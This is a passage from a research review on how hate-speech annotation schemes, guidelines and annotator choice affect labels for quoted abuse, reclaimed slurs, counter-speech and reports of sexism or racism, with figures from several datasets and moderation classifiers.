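| Innocent homonym (the pub) | The word means a meatball | Homonym |

If the annotator learned that a gay man had sent the greeting to his friends, she could label it "reclaimed". The label "speaker unknown" is better than a guess, because anyone who uses the data can then see that the annotator lacked information.

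The procedure would also wrongly label "Nobody wants you here, f-word" as derogatory if one gay friend said it to another as a joke. Kurrek and colleagues found many such mistakes in a parody forum for transgender people. They took 100 of its comments labelled "derogatory" and relabelled them with access to each author's history and the rest of the conversation. The label changed for 44 of them. In one, a transgender author joked about being stuck in "[t-word] reality".

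This shows that annotators can fail to realize they need to know who is speaking. The share of derogatory labels that are wrong may not be 44% across the whole collection, because this forum exists for jokes of this kind. Annotators can't reasonably answer "speaker unknown" for every insult that might be a joke, but they should consider that answer when a comment comes from a place where the targeted group jokes about itself.

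Some comments also need two labels. "It's not fair to blame Chinese scientists, blame their lying government" defends one set of people and attacks another. The 2020 scheme allows one label per tweet and ranks hostility above counter-speech, so this tweet counts as hostile. CAD allows several labels, which is better here because users of the data can see both the defence and the attack. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) restricts its "supportive" label to text that counters hate without being hateful, so annotators can't record that a hateful reply also opposed hate.

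### Which labels annotators apply consistently

The table shows how often annotators agreed on labels in three of the datasets. "Disputed" means the two annotators chose different labels and the researchers had to decide.

| Dataset | Label | Texts with the label | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kurrek and colleagues | Derogatory | 20,531 | 9% disputed |
| Kurrek and colleagues | Homonym | 1,998 | 32% disputed |
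| Kurrek and colleagues | Other non-derogatory | 16,729 | 35% disputed |
| Kurrek and colleagues | Reclaimed | 553 | 68% disputed |
| Vidgen and colleagues, 2020 | Discussion of prejudice | 1,029 | kappa 0.46 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, 2020 | Counter-speech | 116 | kappa 0.33 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, 2021 | Non-hateful slur | 149 | kappa 0.75 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, 2021 | Counter-speech | 220 | kappa 0.27 |

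Annotators had the most trouble with reclaimed slurs. Both members of a pair chose "reclaimed" for only about 177 of the 553 comments that ended up with the label, and the researchers decided the rest. Agreement was also low on MultiPRIDE's English posts, and in *IYKYK* annotators from the targeted groups agreed little about the slurs they judged.

Annotators agreed much more on CAD's non-hateful slurs, perhaps because they only had to decide that a slur wasn't hateful, not whether it was a quotation, an objection or a friendly greeting. Most of the other Reddit texts probably contained no slur, which makes it easy to agree that the label doesn't apply. Every comment in Kurrek's collection contained one of three slurs, so its annotators had no such easy cases, and their overall kappa was 0.60.

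Counter-speech is difficult because the annotator has to judge whether a reply opposes the abuse or quietly supports it. If she missed the abuse earlier in the conversation, she'll also miss the counter-speech. When the 2020 team combined counter-speech with discussion of prejudice, the average kappa rose to 0.50. Annotators apparently often agreed that a tweet was about prejudice but disagreed on whether it challenged that prejudice.

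The French tweets suggest that people can reliably recognise reports of sexism. Five master's students in communication and gender labelled the same 1,000 tweets for Chiril and colleagues. Their average kappa was 0.72 when the researchers counted only whether a tweet had sexist content, and 0.71 when they also counted whether it was direct, descriptive or reported, so the finer labels barely reduced agreement. The French equivalents of #MeToo, which the researchers had used as search terms, may have helped the students, because these hashtags suggest that the author is telling her own story.

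Annotators generally find it easier to see that someone is talking about abuse than to work out whose side that person is on or which group they belong to. They should therefore answer the second question in the decision procedure more reliably than the third and fourth, but nobody has tested the procedure on annotators.

### Labels too rare to train on

A label is of little use for training if hardly any texts have it, even if annotators apply it with perfect consistency. Counter-speech made up 0.6% of the East Asia tweets. In CAD, counter-speech made up 0.8% of the labels and non-hateful slurs made up 0.5%.

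The best classifier that Vidgen and colleagues trained on CAD was a BERT model. It found about 9% of the counter-speech in the test set, and only 11% of its counter-speech labels were correct. Its F1 score for counter-speech was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for neutral text.

Besides rarity, missing context could also explain the low score. The annotators had read the whole conversation, but the classifier was given one comment at a time, and by the dataset's definition counter-speech always depends on an earlier comment. A reader couldn't tell that "Sorry but that's just factually incorrect" opposes abuse without seeing the comment it answers. The low score is therefore poor evidence that classifiers can't learn to recognise counter-speech.

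Researchers can find more examples by searching for them. Chiril and colleagues searched for hashtags that women use to describe sexism and found 3,222 reports of sexism, about four times as many as the 825 tweets that were sexist. Kurrek's search for slurs also found many quotations and objections, but the researchers don't count each kind separately.

Reclaimed slurs remained rare even though Kurrek's team deliberately included forums run by and for the targeted groups. Only about 0.16% of the comments with the n-word, or roughly 20, were reclaimed uses. A likely cause is that the team searched for the "-er" spelling and its plural, not the in-group "-a" form. The team might have found many more with a better list of spellings.

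### Merging the labels again

Researchers often combined the new labels before training. The CAD team relabelled comments whose only label was "non-hateful slur" as "neutral", because there were too few to form a class. The 2020 team merged counter-speech with discussion of prejudice. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) describes Kurrek's collection as split almost evenly between derogatory and non-derogatory comments, with the other three categories combined in the non-derogatory group.

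Merging the labels into "abuse" and "not abuse" doesn't have to undo the repair, as long as quotations like the one in the bus victim's story end up under "not abuse". If a website only needs to decide whether to remove a comment, it doesn't matter whether the story was labelled "report" or "neutral".

The yes-or-no task in EXIST counts a tweet as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. The tweet from the woman on the metro therefore gets the same label as one from a man who boasts of groping women. This is a reasonable way to find all the tweets about sexism, but a website that moderated by deleting every tweet labelled "yes" would delete her story.

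The competition's official scoring for source intention has a similar problem. Plaza and colleagues treat confusing "not sexist" with any sexist category as worse than confusing two sexist categories. A moderator judging reports would want nearly the reverse. If a system labels the woman's story "not sexist", the story stays up, but if the system labels it "direct", the site may remove it and warn her.

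The latest edition no longer has a label for reports. *EXIST 2026* (Plaza and Carrillo-De-Albornoz, 2025) announced a competition with only memes and TikTok videos, in which source intention is either direct or judgemental. The organisers had already left out "reported" for memes and videos in 2025. Leaving it out may make sense for memes, but women also describe on video what happened to them, and a calm account that doesn't condemn what happened fits neither label well.

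The 2026 edition also adds measurements of heart rate, brain activity and eye movements from people who viewed the memes and videos. These could indicate distress, but a racing heart doesn't show whether the person in a video is insulting women or describing an insult she received.

### Whether the labels reduced false positives

The best classifier from 2020 had an F1 score of 0.83 across its four remaining categories, and Vidgen and colleagues report that it seldom confused hostility with discussion of prejudice. This is encouraging, but counter-speech made up only about a tenth of the merged category. They examined errors on a tenth of the data, which would have contained about 12 counter-speech tweets, too few to show how the classifier handles them.

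Kurrek and colleagues ran Perspective on 100 comments from each of their four categories and found that it scored reclaimed slurs and the other non-derogatory uses as high as derogatory comments. One comment, in which the author recalls a homeless man calling him a slur, scored 0.889. The labels helped the researchers find Perspective's mistakes, but they didn't train a classifier, so the test doesn't show whether training on the labels would prevent those mistakes.

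Chiril and colleagues trained classifiers with and without a separate class for reports. Their test set had 663 reports, 188 tweets that were direct or descriptive sexism, and 1,532 others.

The best two-class system flagged about 72% of the 851 tweets with sexist content, or 612. At most 188 of these were sexist themselves, so at least 424 were reports of sexism, or 64% of all the reports. These figures are approximate because the published two-class results are slightly inconsistent. The best three-class system labelled about 139 tweets sexist, 74 of them correctly. Even if the other 65 were all reports, it labelled no more than 10% of the reports sexist.

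That is a large improvement for women who report sexism, but the three-class system missed 114 of the 188 sexist tweets (61%), so a website that relied on it would leave most of the sexism up.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of an extra label. The two-class system flagged reports because its training data labelled them as sexist content. A fairer comparison would use a two-class system trained to separate direct and descriptive sexism from everything else, including reports. Chiril and colleagues didn't train such a system, but it might have flagged as few reports as the three-class system did.

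They got higher scores from a cascade, in which one classifier detects sexist content and a second sorts that content into reports and sexism. They give a recall of 97.5% for reports and 81.6% for sexist tweets. These percentages can't apply to the whole test set, because the second classifier would have had to sort about 800 tweets correctly, and the first passed it only about 612 with sexist content. The percentages probably describe only the tweets that reached the second stage.

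None of these projects measured whether the extra labels make annotators less likely to call quoted abuse toxic. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning annotators to one of two answer sheets for the same comments, one with only "abusive" and "not abusive" and the other with the additional labels. They would then convert the second group's answers to "abusive" or "not abusive" and compare how often each group flagged harmless quotations and missed real attacks. Kern and colleagues have already compared answer sheets this way, so the experiment would mainly require adding a box for reported speech and choosing comments that contain enough of it.

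## Rewriting the instructions to annotators

A separate label for reports of abuse helps only if annotators know when to choose it, and even a project that keeps its old labels can explain them better. The easiest fix is therefore to change the guideline, for example by adding the sentence "Judge what the author is doing, not the words he repeats." Experiments show that instructions can change labels a great deal, but it is much harder to show that the new labels are more accurate.

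### What a better instruction has to achieve

A good instruction reduces false positives on quotations, reclaimed slurs and harmless posts in AAE, while annotators still flag nearly all the real abuse. Researchers should count errors on each kind of harmless text separately, because an instruction can reduce errors on one kind and increase them on another. For example, if a guideline allowed slurs "only when the author is repeating someone else", annotators would probably leave the bus victim's story unflagged but flag the Pride greeting more often.

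Neither fewer flagged texts nor higher agreement among annotators is enough to show that new instructions work. Workers who read a note about AAE called fewer AAE tweets offensive, but nobody knows whether the tweets they stopped flagging were the harmless ones. Annotators who all followed the rule "every slur is hate speech" would agree with each other, but they would wrongly flag the victim's story, the greeting and the pub menu.

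So researchers need comments whose correct labels they have established beforehand, preferably with help from people who know the commenters' communities. They can then randomly assign annotators to the old or new instructions and compare both kinds of error between the two groups.

This takes more comments than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one error rate to another at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly this many judgements in each group:

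n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a new instruction cuts the false positive rate on quotations from 20% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 judgements of quotations in each group. If the instruction also lowers the share of abuse that annotators catch from 90% to 88%, detecting that loss takes about 3,800 judgements of abusive comments in each group. The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, so the exact numbers depend on the design. A small study can easily detect the benefit of an instruction and miss the loss, which is a reason to be suspicious when researchers report that a new instruction barely reduced the share of abuse caught.

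The rewritten instructions also have to help with texts that differ from their examples. An annotator who has read that "he called me a [slur]" is harmless may recognise only that phrase. A fair test uses other slurs and other ways of reporting that someone said them, and includes comments written after the rule became public.

### Posts about racism on neighbourhood platforms

People who report abuse don't always quote a slur. On neighbourhood platforms, for example, some residents describe racism they have encountered nearby. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, used millions of posts to study how algorithms and neighbours respond to such reports.

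Lee compared posts about racism with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. This comparison is sensible because people complaining about anything may sound angry, and anger alone might get a post flagged. Both algorithms and people censored the posts about racism more often.

Later work from the same project tested five widely used moderation algorithms from major platforms, including the newest language models at the time. All five disproportionately flagged posts by people who said they had been targets of racism. Human users also disproportionately flagged such posts for removal.

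The algorithms and the neighbours may have flagged posts for different reasons. A toxicity-scoring algorithm can react to words about race, or to a hostile remark that the author repeats. A neighbour may understand that the author is the victim and still want the post removed, because he thinks it will start an argument or because it accuses someone on his street. Explaining the difference between use and mention wouldn't help, because he already understands it.

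Removing such a post also affects people who didn't write it. Lee reports that people who saw the censorship felt more alienated from the community and the platform. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed it thought worse of the community and of their own place in it. A count of wrongly removed posts therefore understates the damage if other users notice the removals. If a filter blocks a post before anybody sees it, the damage falls mainly on the author.

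The researchers then reframed the guideline that users read before deciding what to flag. Users across the political spectrum who read the new version silenced fewer of these posts. That is encouraging for annotation because paid annotators also differ in their politics, and an instruction that persuaded only those who already sympathised with a post's author would leave them divided.

Flagging a neighbour's post differs somewhat from annotation, though. The user acts on his own behalf and may never look at another post, while an annotator applies someone else's rule to hundreds of posts. A guideline could also reduce the flagging of victims' posts simply by making people reluctant to flag anything. To rule that out, researchers must show the same people posts that should come down and check that they still flag them.

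### A definition that changed answers but not agreement

A definition is the obvious thing to put in a guideline. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether one helps, using German tweets about the refugee crisis. They collected the tweets using ten hashtags that people can use insultingly, and removed replies, retweets and anything hard to understand.

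Two researchers first labelled each of 541 of the tweets. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38, although all the researchers knew the published definitions and had already removed the most confusing tweets.

They then recruited 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets. They randomly assigned 25 users to a survey that showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

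| | With Twitter's definition | Without a definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets that Twitter should ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Participants who saw no definition thought Twitter should ban fewer than half as many tweets as they called hate speech. Those who saw Twitter's definition gave the same answer to both questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. They apparently treated the two as one question because Twitter had written its definition as a list of things users may not do.

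The definition therefore nearly doubled the share of tweets that people wanted to ban, but it did not consistently make them agree more. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 tweets, though a large improvement in agreement would probably have been visible.

The definition also barely changed which tweets people were most likely to call hate speech. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of participants in each group who called it hate speech, and the correlation between the two groups was 0.895. If people mistake a quotation for an attack when they have no definition, they may still do so when given one like this. Ross and colleagues didn't separate quotations from other tweets, so their results can't confirm this.

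Twitter's rule prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. The bus victim does none of this, so a careful reader would judge that his story doesn't break the rule. But the definition doesn't mention quotation or reclaimed slurs, so readers have to work out for themselves that a story containing a slur can be acceptable. The survey also drew attention to individual words by inviting participants who found a tweet offensive to list the words that offended them.

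Ross and colleagues conclude that annotators need more detailed instructions.

### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

More detailed instructions help only if annotators know to apply the rule rather than give their own view. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which annotators say what they think, from prescriptive instructions, under which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

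A descriptive instruction asks annotators how they feel about a comment, so an annotator who finds the bus victim's story hateful has answered correctly. Researchers can't reduce false positives in such data, because a false positive requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asked. Descriptive data is better suited to purposes such as finding out which comments distress which readers.

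Many datasets are neither prescriptive nor descriptive. Davidson and colleagues gave workers a definition, but it depended partly on what the tweet's author intended, which the workers had to guess, so Röttger and colleagues place the dataset in neither category. The labels don't show whether the workers who labelled the football tweet hate speech misapplied the definition or gave their honest opinion of the team's name.

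Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 tweets from that dataset. They chose tweets on which the original workers had split two to one, and half of these tweets had the label "hateful". Three groups of 20 British workers, with equal numbers of men and women, each labelled all 200 tweets after reading a different instruction.

| Instruction | Pairs of answers that matched | Kappa |
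|---|---:|---:|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with a two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. The two-part definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group, had no measurable effect. This fits the German results and suggests that annotators given a short definition fall back on their own opinions. The tweets that divided annotators given the definition also tended to divide those asked for their opinions, which supports this explanation.

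The detailed guidelines may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also asked the group that received them to judge objectively and set personal feelings aside, while the prompt for the group with the short definition did not include this request. It seems unlikely that one sentence caused most of the improvement, but it would be easy to add to a guideline and might help annotators distinguish their own distress from derogation.

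The choice of tweets also affects how much detailed guidelines help. Even with minimal guidelines, annotators can agree very well on texts that are clearly hateful or clearly harmless, as they did on HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues picked tweets that people had already disagreed about, where detailed guidelines had the most room to improve agreement. The improvement would be smaller on a random sample.

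A little arithmetic shows how far these answers were from the old labels. The agreement expected by chance is

(observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.937 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.71

With two possible answers, chance agreement of 0.71 means that annotators gave one answer about 17% of the time and the other about 83%. The figures don't show which answer was rarer. But the old majority labels split the tweets evenly, so at least a third of the new answers must have contradicted them.

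Either the original labels were often wrong or the detailed guidelines were based on a different idea of hate speech. To find out, someone would have to read the tweets and decide which label was better for each quotation or friendly use of a slur.

Röttger and colleagues argue that a written rule can be inspected, though they don't claim that prescriptive labels are more accurate. If a guideline doesn't mention quotation, an outsider can notice the gap and object, which is impossible when the rule exists only in annotators' heads. They also warn that writing the rule means choosing one belief over others, and that marginalized people lose out if they have no part in the choice. For example, a committee with no gay members might write a careful exception for news reports but overlook the Pride greeting.

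Annotators need training and time to consult long guidelines, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave cases to personal judgement. Facebook moderators worked with a document of about 300 pages, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021.

Unclear wording also doesn't cause every disagreement, which may be why agreement was low in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* despite its careful instructions. Annotators can learn from instructions what would make a greeting friendly, but not who sent it.

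### What remains after training

Annotators' labels matter mostly because classifiers learn from them, so a new instruction achieves little if its effect disappears in training. Kern and colleagues' experiment on answer sheets is useful here because they also trained models on the labels from each of their five layouts.

They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, with three annotators per tweet in each layout. They trained each BERT model ten times and averaged the results. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive texts and its accuracy on negative texts. Guessing would score 0.5.

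| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy on hate speech | Labelled offensive | Accuracy on offensive language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 0.690 | 51.6% | 0.772 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 0.704 | 58.8% | 0.792 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 0.681 | 58.5% | 0.802 |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 0.701 | 54.4% | 0.797 |
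| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 31.8% | 0.696 | 59.0% | 0.794 |

The layouts changed the models' accuracy less than they changed the labels. The models' predictions also agreed across layouts more than the labels did. When Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels for hate speech from any two layouts, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60. It was between 0.75 and 0.84 for the predictions of models trained on annotations from those layouts.

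Training seems to have averaged out many of the annotators' differences. This is less surprising given that different people worked on each layout, and two groups with the same layout would also have disagreed about some tweets. The study didn't include two such groups, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement the layouts caused.

A model trained on labels from one layout also did no better on test labels from that layout than on labels from the others. If each layout had led annotators to follow its own consistent rule, the model would probably have learned that rule and done best on labels from the same layout. The layouts probably made annotators somewhat more or less willing to say "yes" without changing their idea of hate speech.

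A new guideline about quotation needs to lead most annotators to stop labeling most quotations "abusive". That gives a classifier a pattern to learn, provided the data contains enough quotations. If the guideline only makes annotators a little more hesitant, they will leave the label off some quotations more or less at random, and a classifier may learn nothing about quotation from them.

The order of the questions also matters. In three of the four comparisons from the table, annotators said "yes" to a question less often when it came second. The largest drop, from 59.0% to 54.4%, was for offensive language when annotators answered one question for all the tweets and then went through them again for the other. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators were tired by the second round. They also cite an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that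 question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

If a guideline includes a question about whether the writer is repeating someone else's words, that question should probably come early, before annotators settle on "abusive" or start looking for shortcuts. Survey researchers have long known that people settle for an adequate answer to save effort, and sometimes give a false one to avoid follow-up questions. If "yes, it's a quotation" led to two more questions and "no" led to the next comment, some annotators would soon stop marking comments as quotations.

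Kern and colleagues raise a related problem with datasets in which a language model suggests a label and a reviewer checks it. Reviewers tend to rely too much on the suggestion. Even an excellent guideline may then have little effect, because the model has already suggested "toxic" before the reviewer reads the victim's story.

### Language models that read the rule

Researchers who use a language model as the annotator can test dozens of versions of a guideline in an afternoon. The model processes the guideline again for every comment, without fatigue. It can still misapply the guideline, and experiments suggest that the effect of a particular wording is hard to predict.

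*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks published definitions of hate speech into their conceptual parts. For example, only some definitions mention the possible consequences of hate speech or acknowledge that it can be implicit. The researchers combined the parts into different definitions and used them in prompts without labelled examples. They tested the prompts on HateCheck's artificial sentences, a dataset that people created with a model's help, and real comments.

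The definition affected how well the models classified the texts, but the effect varied by model and dataset. A website therefore can't assume that a definition that worked in somebody else's experiment will work with its own model. It has to test the wording on that model and on comments like those its users post.

Overall scores can also hide a definition's effect on quotations and reclaimed slurs. Telling a model that hate speech can be implicit should help it catch the tweet denying that anyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants has a right to live in the United States. It might also make the model more likely to flag a harmless report that mentions a group and an insult. On HateCheck, a definition could raise the overall score by helping the model catch more hateful sentences, even if the model did worse on the 173 quotations and 81 reclaimed slurs.

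Exceptions for particular cases have had clearer effects, at least in older models. A rule exempting text that debunks hateful language reduced GPT-4's false positives on counter-speech. Worked examples helped models use information about a post's author. In both cases, though, some models then missed more abuse.

*Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* describes a prompt based on the political scientist Katharine Gelber's definition of hate speech, which takes systemic discrimination into account. In principle, this should help with counter-speech, because someone who objects to a slur isn't contributing to discrimination. The test used ten pieces of counter-speech that Perspective had wrongly flagged and ten politely worded hateful texts that it had missed. With the new prompt, models classified about 70% to 80% of the texts correctly.

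That is promising but very weak evidence. If a model got 15 of 20 right, its true accuracy on texts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A program that flagged nothing would score 50%, since half the texts were harmless. Nearly any other system would look better than Perspective, because the test included only texts that Perspective had got wrong. To show that the definition helped, one would have to ask the same models a plain question, without the definition, about the same texts.

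The choice of model may matter more than the wording. Neil Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Some systems flagged content that others did not, and the inconsistencies were larger for some demographic groups than for others. Newer models have since replaced most of these systems, and they may be more consistent. If a website changes its prompt and model at the same time, its operators won't know which change reduced its errors.

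With fairly little work, researchers can write five equivalent versions of the old instruction and five of the new one, then run all ten. If the false positive rate on quotations varies as much among the five old versions as it does between old and new, the apparent improvement may be due to chance differences in wording. Running each version with the questions in a different order would also show whether models share people's sensitivity to layout, which Kern and colleagues considered an open question in 2023.

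### Attacks written as quotations

Abusers can also exploit an exception for quotation. If a website announces that it allows quoted slurs, someone who wants to insult Dan can write, "A lot of people would call Dan an f-word. Just quoting!" The writer has quoted nobody in particular, and Dan will still understand the insult.

Old data can make this risk look smaller than it is. People who posted before the rule existed had no reason to disguise their attacks, so a test on their comments will include few disguised attacks. A rule may pass that test and then work less well every month as users learn how it works.

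Suppose a website receives 1,000 attacks and 200 harmless quotations a week. Under the old rule, annotators catch 900 of the attacks and wrongly remove 60 of the quotations. A new rule exempts anything that looks like a quotation, and wrong removals fall to 10. If the attackers don't adapt, the site has saved 50 harmless comments at no cost. But each attacker who adds quotation marks now escapes, and 90% of them would have been caught before. Once about 5.6% of the attackers do this, the site misses 50 more attacks a week, as many as the harmless comments it saves. (The numbers are invented.)

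Now suppose the rule exempts quotations only if the author doesn't endorse the insult or aim it at anyone, and that annotators using this rule catch 70% of the attacks disguised as quotations. The disguise then helps attackers much less, and a quarter of them would have to use it before the site missed 50 more attacks.

The exception should therefore be worded so that it depends on what the author does with the quoted words, not on punctuation. The four-question decision procedure already covers authors who endorse an insult or taunt someone with it. A guideline should add that a comment is also abusive if its author applies the insult to someone.

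An annotator who follows this would flag "A lot of people would call Dan an f-word," because the author is applying the word to Dan while attributing it to invented people. She would not flag "Two men called me an f-word on the bus last night."

Annotators should give little weight to phrases such as "just quoting" or "not my words", since an abuser can easily add them. An objection to the slur is better evidence because it makes the sentence harder to use as an insult to the target, as in "Ray called Dan an f-word, and he should be ashamed of himself". A claim to belong to the targeted group is also easy to add. Most people who make this claim are probably telling the truth, but a guideline that accepts it as a complete defence encourages abusers to make it too.

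Researchers could test whether annotators can apply such an exception by using paired comments, as Yadav and Bhardwaj did for classifiers. Both comments would contain the same quotation but end differently. For example, the commenter quotes his grandfather's warning about f-words in both, then adds "Wise man" in one and "I never brought a friend home" in the other.

Reports that neither object to a slur nor endorse it would still be difficult to label. "Ray called Dan an f-word" could come from a worried friend or from a colleague who emails it to Dan every morning. No instruction can help an annotator tell these cases apart if they see the sentence once, without knowing who received it or how often.

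## Choosing the annotators and combining their answers

A straight annotator can follow an excellent guideline and still not know how gay friends greet each other. One proposal is therefore to have members of the group a comment targets label it. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that their opinion should count because abuse does the most harm to the people it targets, and that they are also likely to know more about it from experience. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students.

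Ordinary recruitment gives LGBTQ annotators little influence. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) put the LGBTQ share of the US population at 4.5% in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* If the annotator pool has the same share and five annotators label each comment, about 79% of comments get no LGBTQ annotator, and fewer than one in 1,000 get an LGBTQ majority.

Hiring in-group annotators will change the labels only if those annotators judge the same texts differently from other people, and will improve the labels only if they are also right more often, which is harder to test.

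### Annotators' beliefs and annotators' race

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two online studies of how Americans' identities and beliefs relate to the labels they choose. They measured seven attitudes: support for unrestricted offensive speech; belief that hate speech does harm; racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities; traditionalism; empathy; altruism; and "language purism", the belief that there is a correct way to use English.

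In the first study, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts contained swear words, including one complaining about mosquito bites. Five were in African American English. The other five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference."

People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). Racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation (the squared correlation) in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. No attitude or identity was significantly linked to how offensive people found the AAE posts.

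The second study was more like an ordinary annotation project, with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. They rated AAE posts as more offensive, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing the n-word with an "-a" ending.

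Many of the AAE posts in the second study contained swear words or slurs. In the first study, conservatives and traditionalists rated swearing as more offensive even when it wasn't in AAE, so some of those in the second study may have reacted to the swearing rather than the dialect. There is strong evidence that racist beliefs lead annotators to excuse anti-Black posts, but only weak evidence that they lead annotators to penalise AAE.

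Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between white and Black annotators' toxicity ratings of AAE posts in either study, though they had expected white annotators to rate the posts as more toxic. In the first study, the two groups' ratings of offensiveness differed by 0.14 standard deviations. Only about 80 participants were Black, so the true difference could plausibly be from zero to more than a third of a standard deviation. Race is also a poor proxy for knowledge of a dialect, since many Black Americans don't speak AAE and some who do may disapprove of it in writing. A project that wants annotators who understand "I saw his ass yesterday" should recruit people who speak AAE, and could check their knowledge of it with a short test.

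Researchers could also select annotators by attitude, for example by excluding people who score high on a measure of racist beliefs. This would probably catch more anti-Black posts. But choosing annotators for their beliefs partly determines the labels, so researchers who do this should say so when they release the data. Selecting by attitude also doesn't guarantee an unbiased classifier. One trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

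### Three groups label the same comments

Goyal and colleagues compared in-group and out-group annotators on a much larger scale. They took 25,500 comments from news sites, a third of which mentioned Black people and another third LGBTQ people. The annotators were an African American group, an LGBTQ group and a control group of people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

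The groups differed very little on average. The control group's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ group's. If the control group called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ group would call about 20.7% toxic. The African American and control groups did not differ significantly on toxicity, but the African American group was more likely to see threats and identity attacks and less likely to see insults.

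Large disagreements on individual comments can cancel out, leaving only a small average difference between groups. On about 12% of comments, each specialised group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of that is chance, since two sets of five people from the same group would also disagree. But 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages matched.

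One of these comments quoted abuse in order to object to it, criticising "the 'he did this because he is gay' bigotry". Four of the five control annotators rated it toxic, and none of the five LGBTQ annotators did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ annotators rated it toxic, and none of the control annotators did. The researchers picked such examples from the comments with the largest disagreements, so the examples show what in-group annotators can notice, but not how often they notice it.

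The screening may have made the groups more alike. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and saw an explanation when they got one wrong. People who didn't share the researchers' idea of toxicity would have had trouble passing, whichever group they belonged to.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each group's labels and tested all three on HateCheck. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one. The classifier trained on the LGBTQ group's labels scored 0.79, the control classifier 0.75 and the African American one 0.71. The order reversed on the original labels for the news comments, where the LGBTQ classifier scored 0.87, the control 0.90 and the African American one 0.91. HateCheck is the better test here, because the other labels came from ordinary crowd workers,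 and the specialised groups are supposed to improve on their judgement.

The African American group's classifier was also worse than the control at separating harmless comments containing "gay" or "queer" from toxic comments about other things. Belonging to one targeted group doesn't make someone an expert on another, so annotators need to belong to the group the comment is about.

Other comparisons give mixed results on whether out-group annotators are too strict or too lenient. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), out-group annotators rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than in-group annotators did, and content targeting Asians as less toxic. The paper treats the in-group ratings as correct, so it describes out-group annotators as overestimating harm for the first three groups and missing it for Asians.

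Group membership may also matter less than it seems. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in three splits of its data. The only two that did so on their own were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed. That is close to circular, since people who want a post removed usually find it toxic. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), by contrast, found that ethnicity helped explain polarised labels in all but one of the datasets it tested. Both results can be right, because ethnicity can explain part of why annotators are divided without being much use for predicting one person's answer.

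### Three slurs and 21 in-group annotators

If members of the targeted group disagree with each other, it isn't obvious whose answer should replace the majority's. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* reports how much they disagree. The researchers selected 100 posts each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word (a slur for women). Twenty-one annotators each labelled all 100 posts for a slur that targets a group they belong to.

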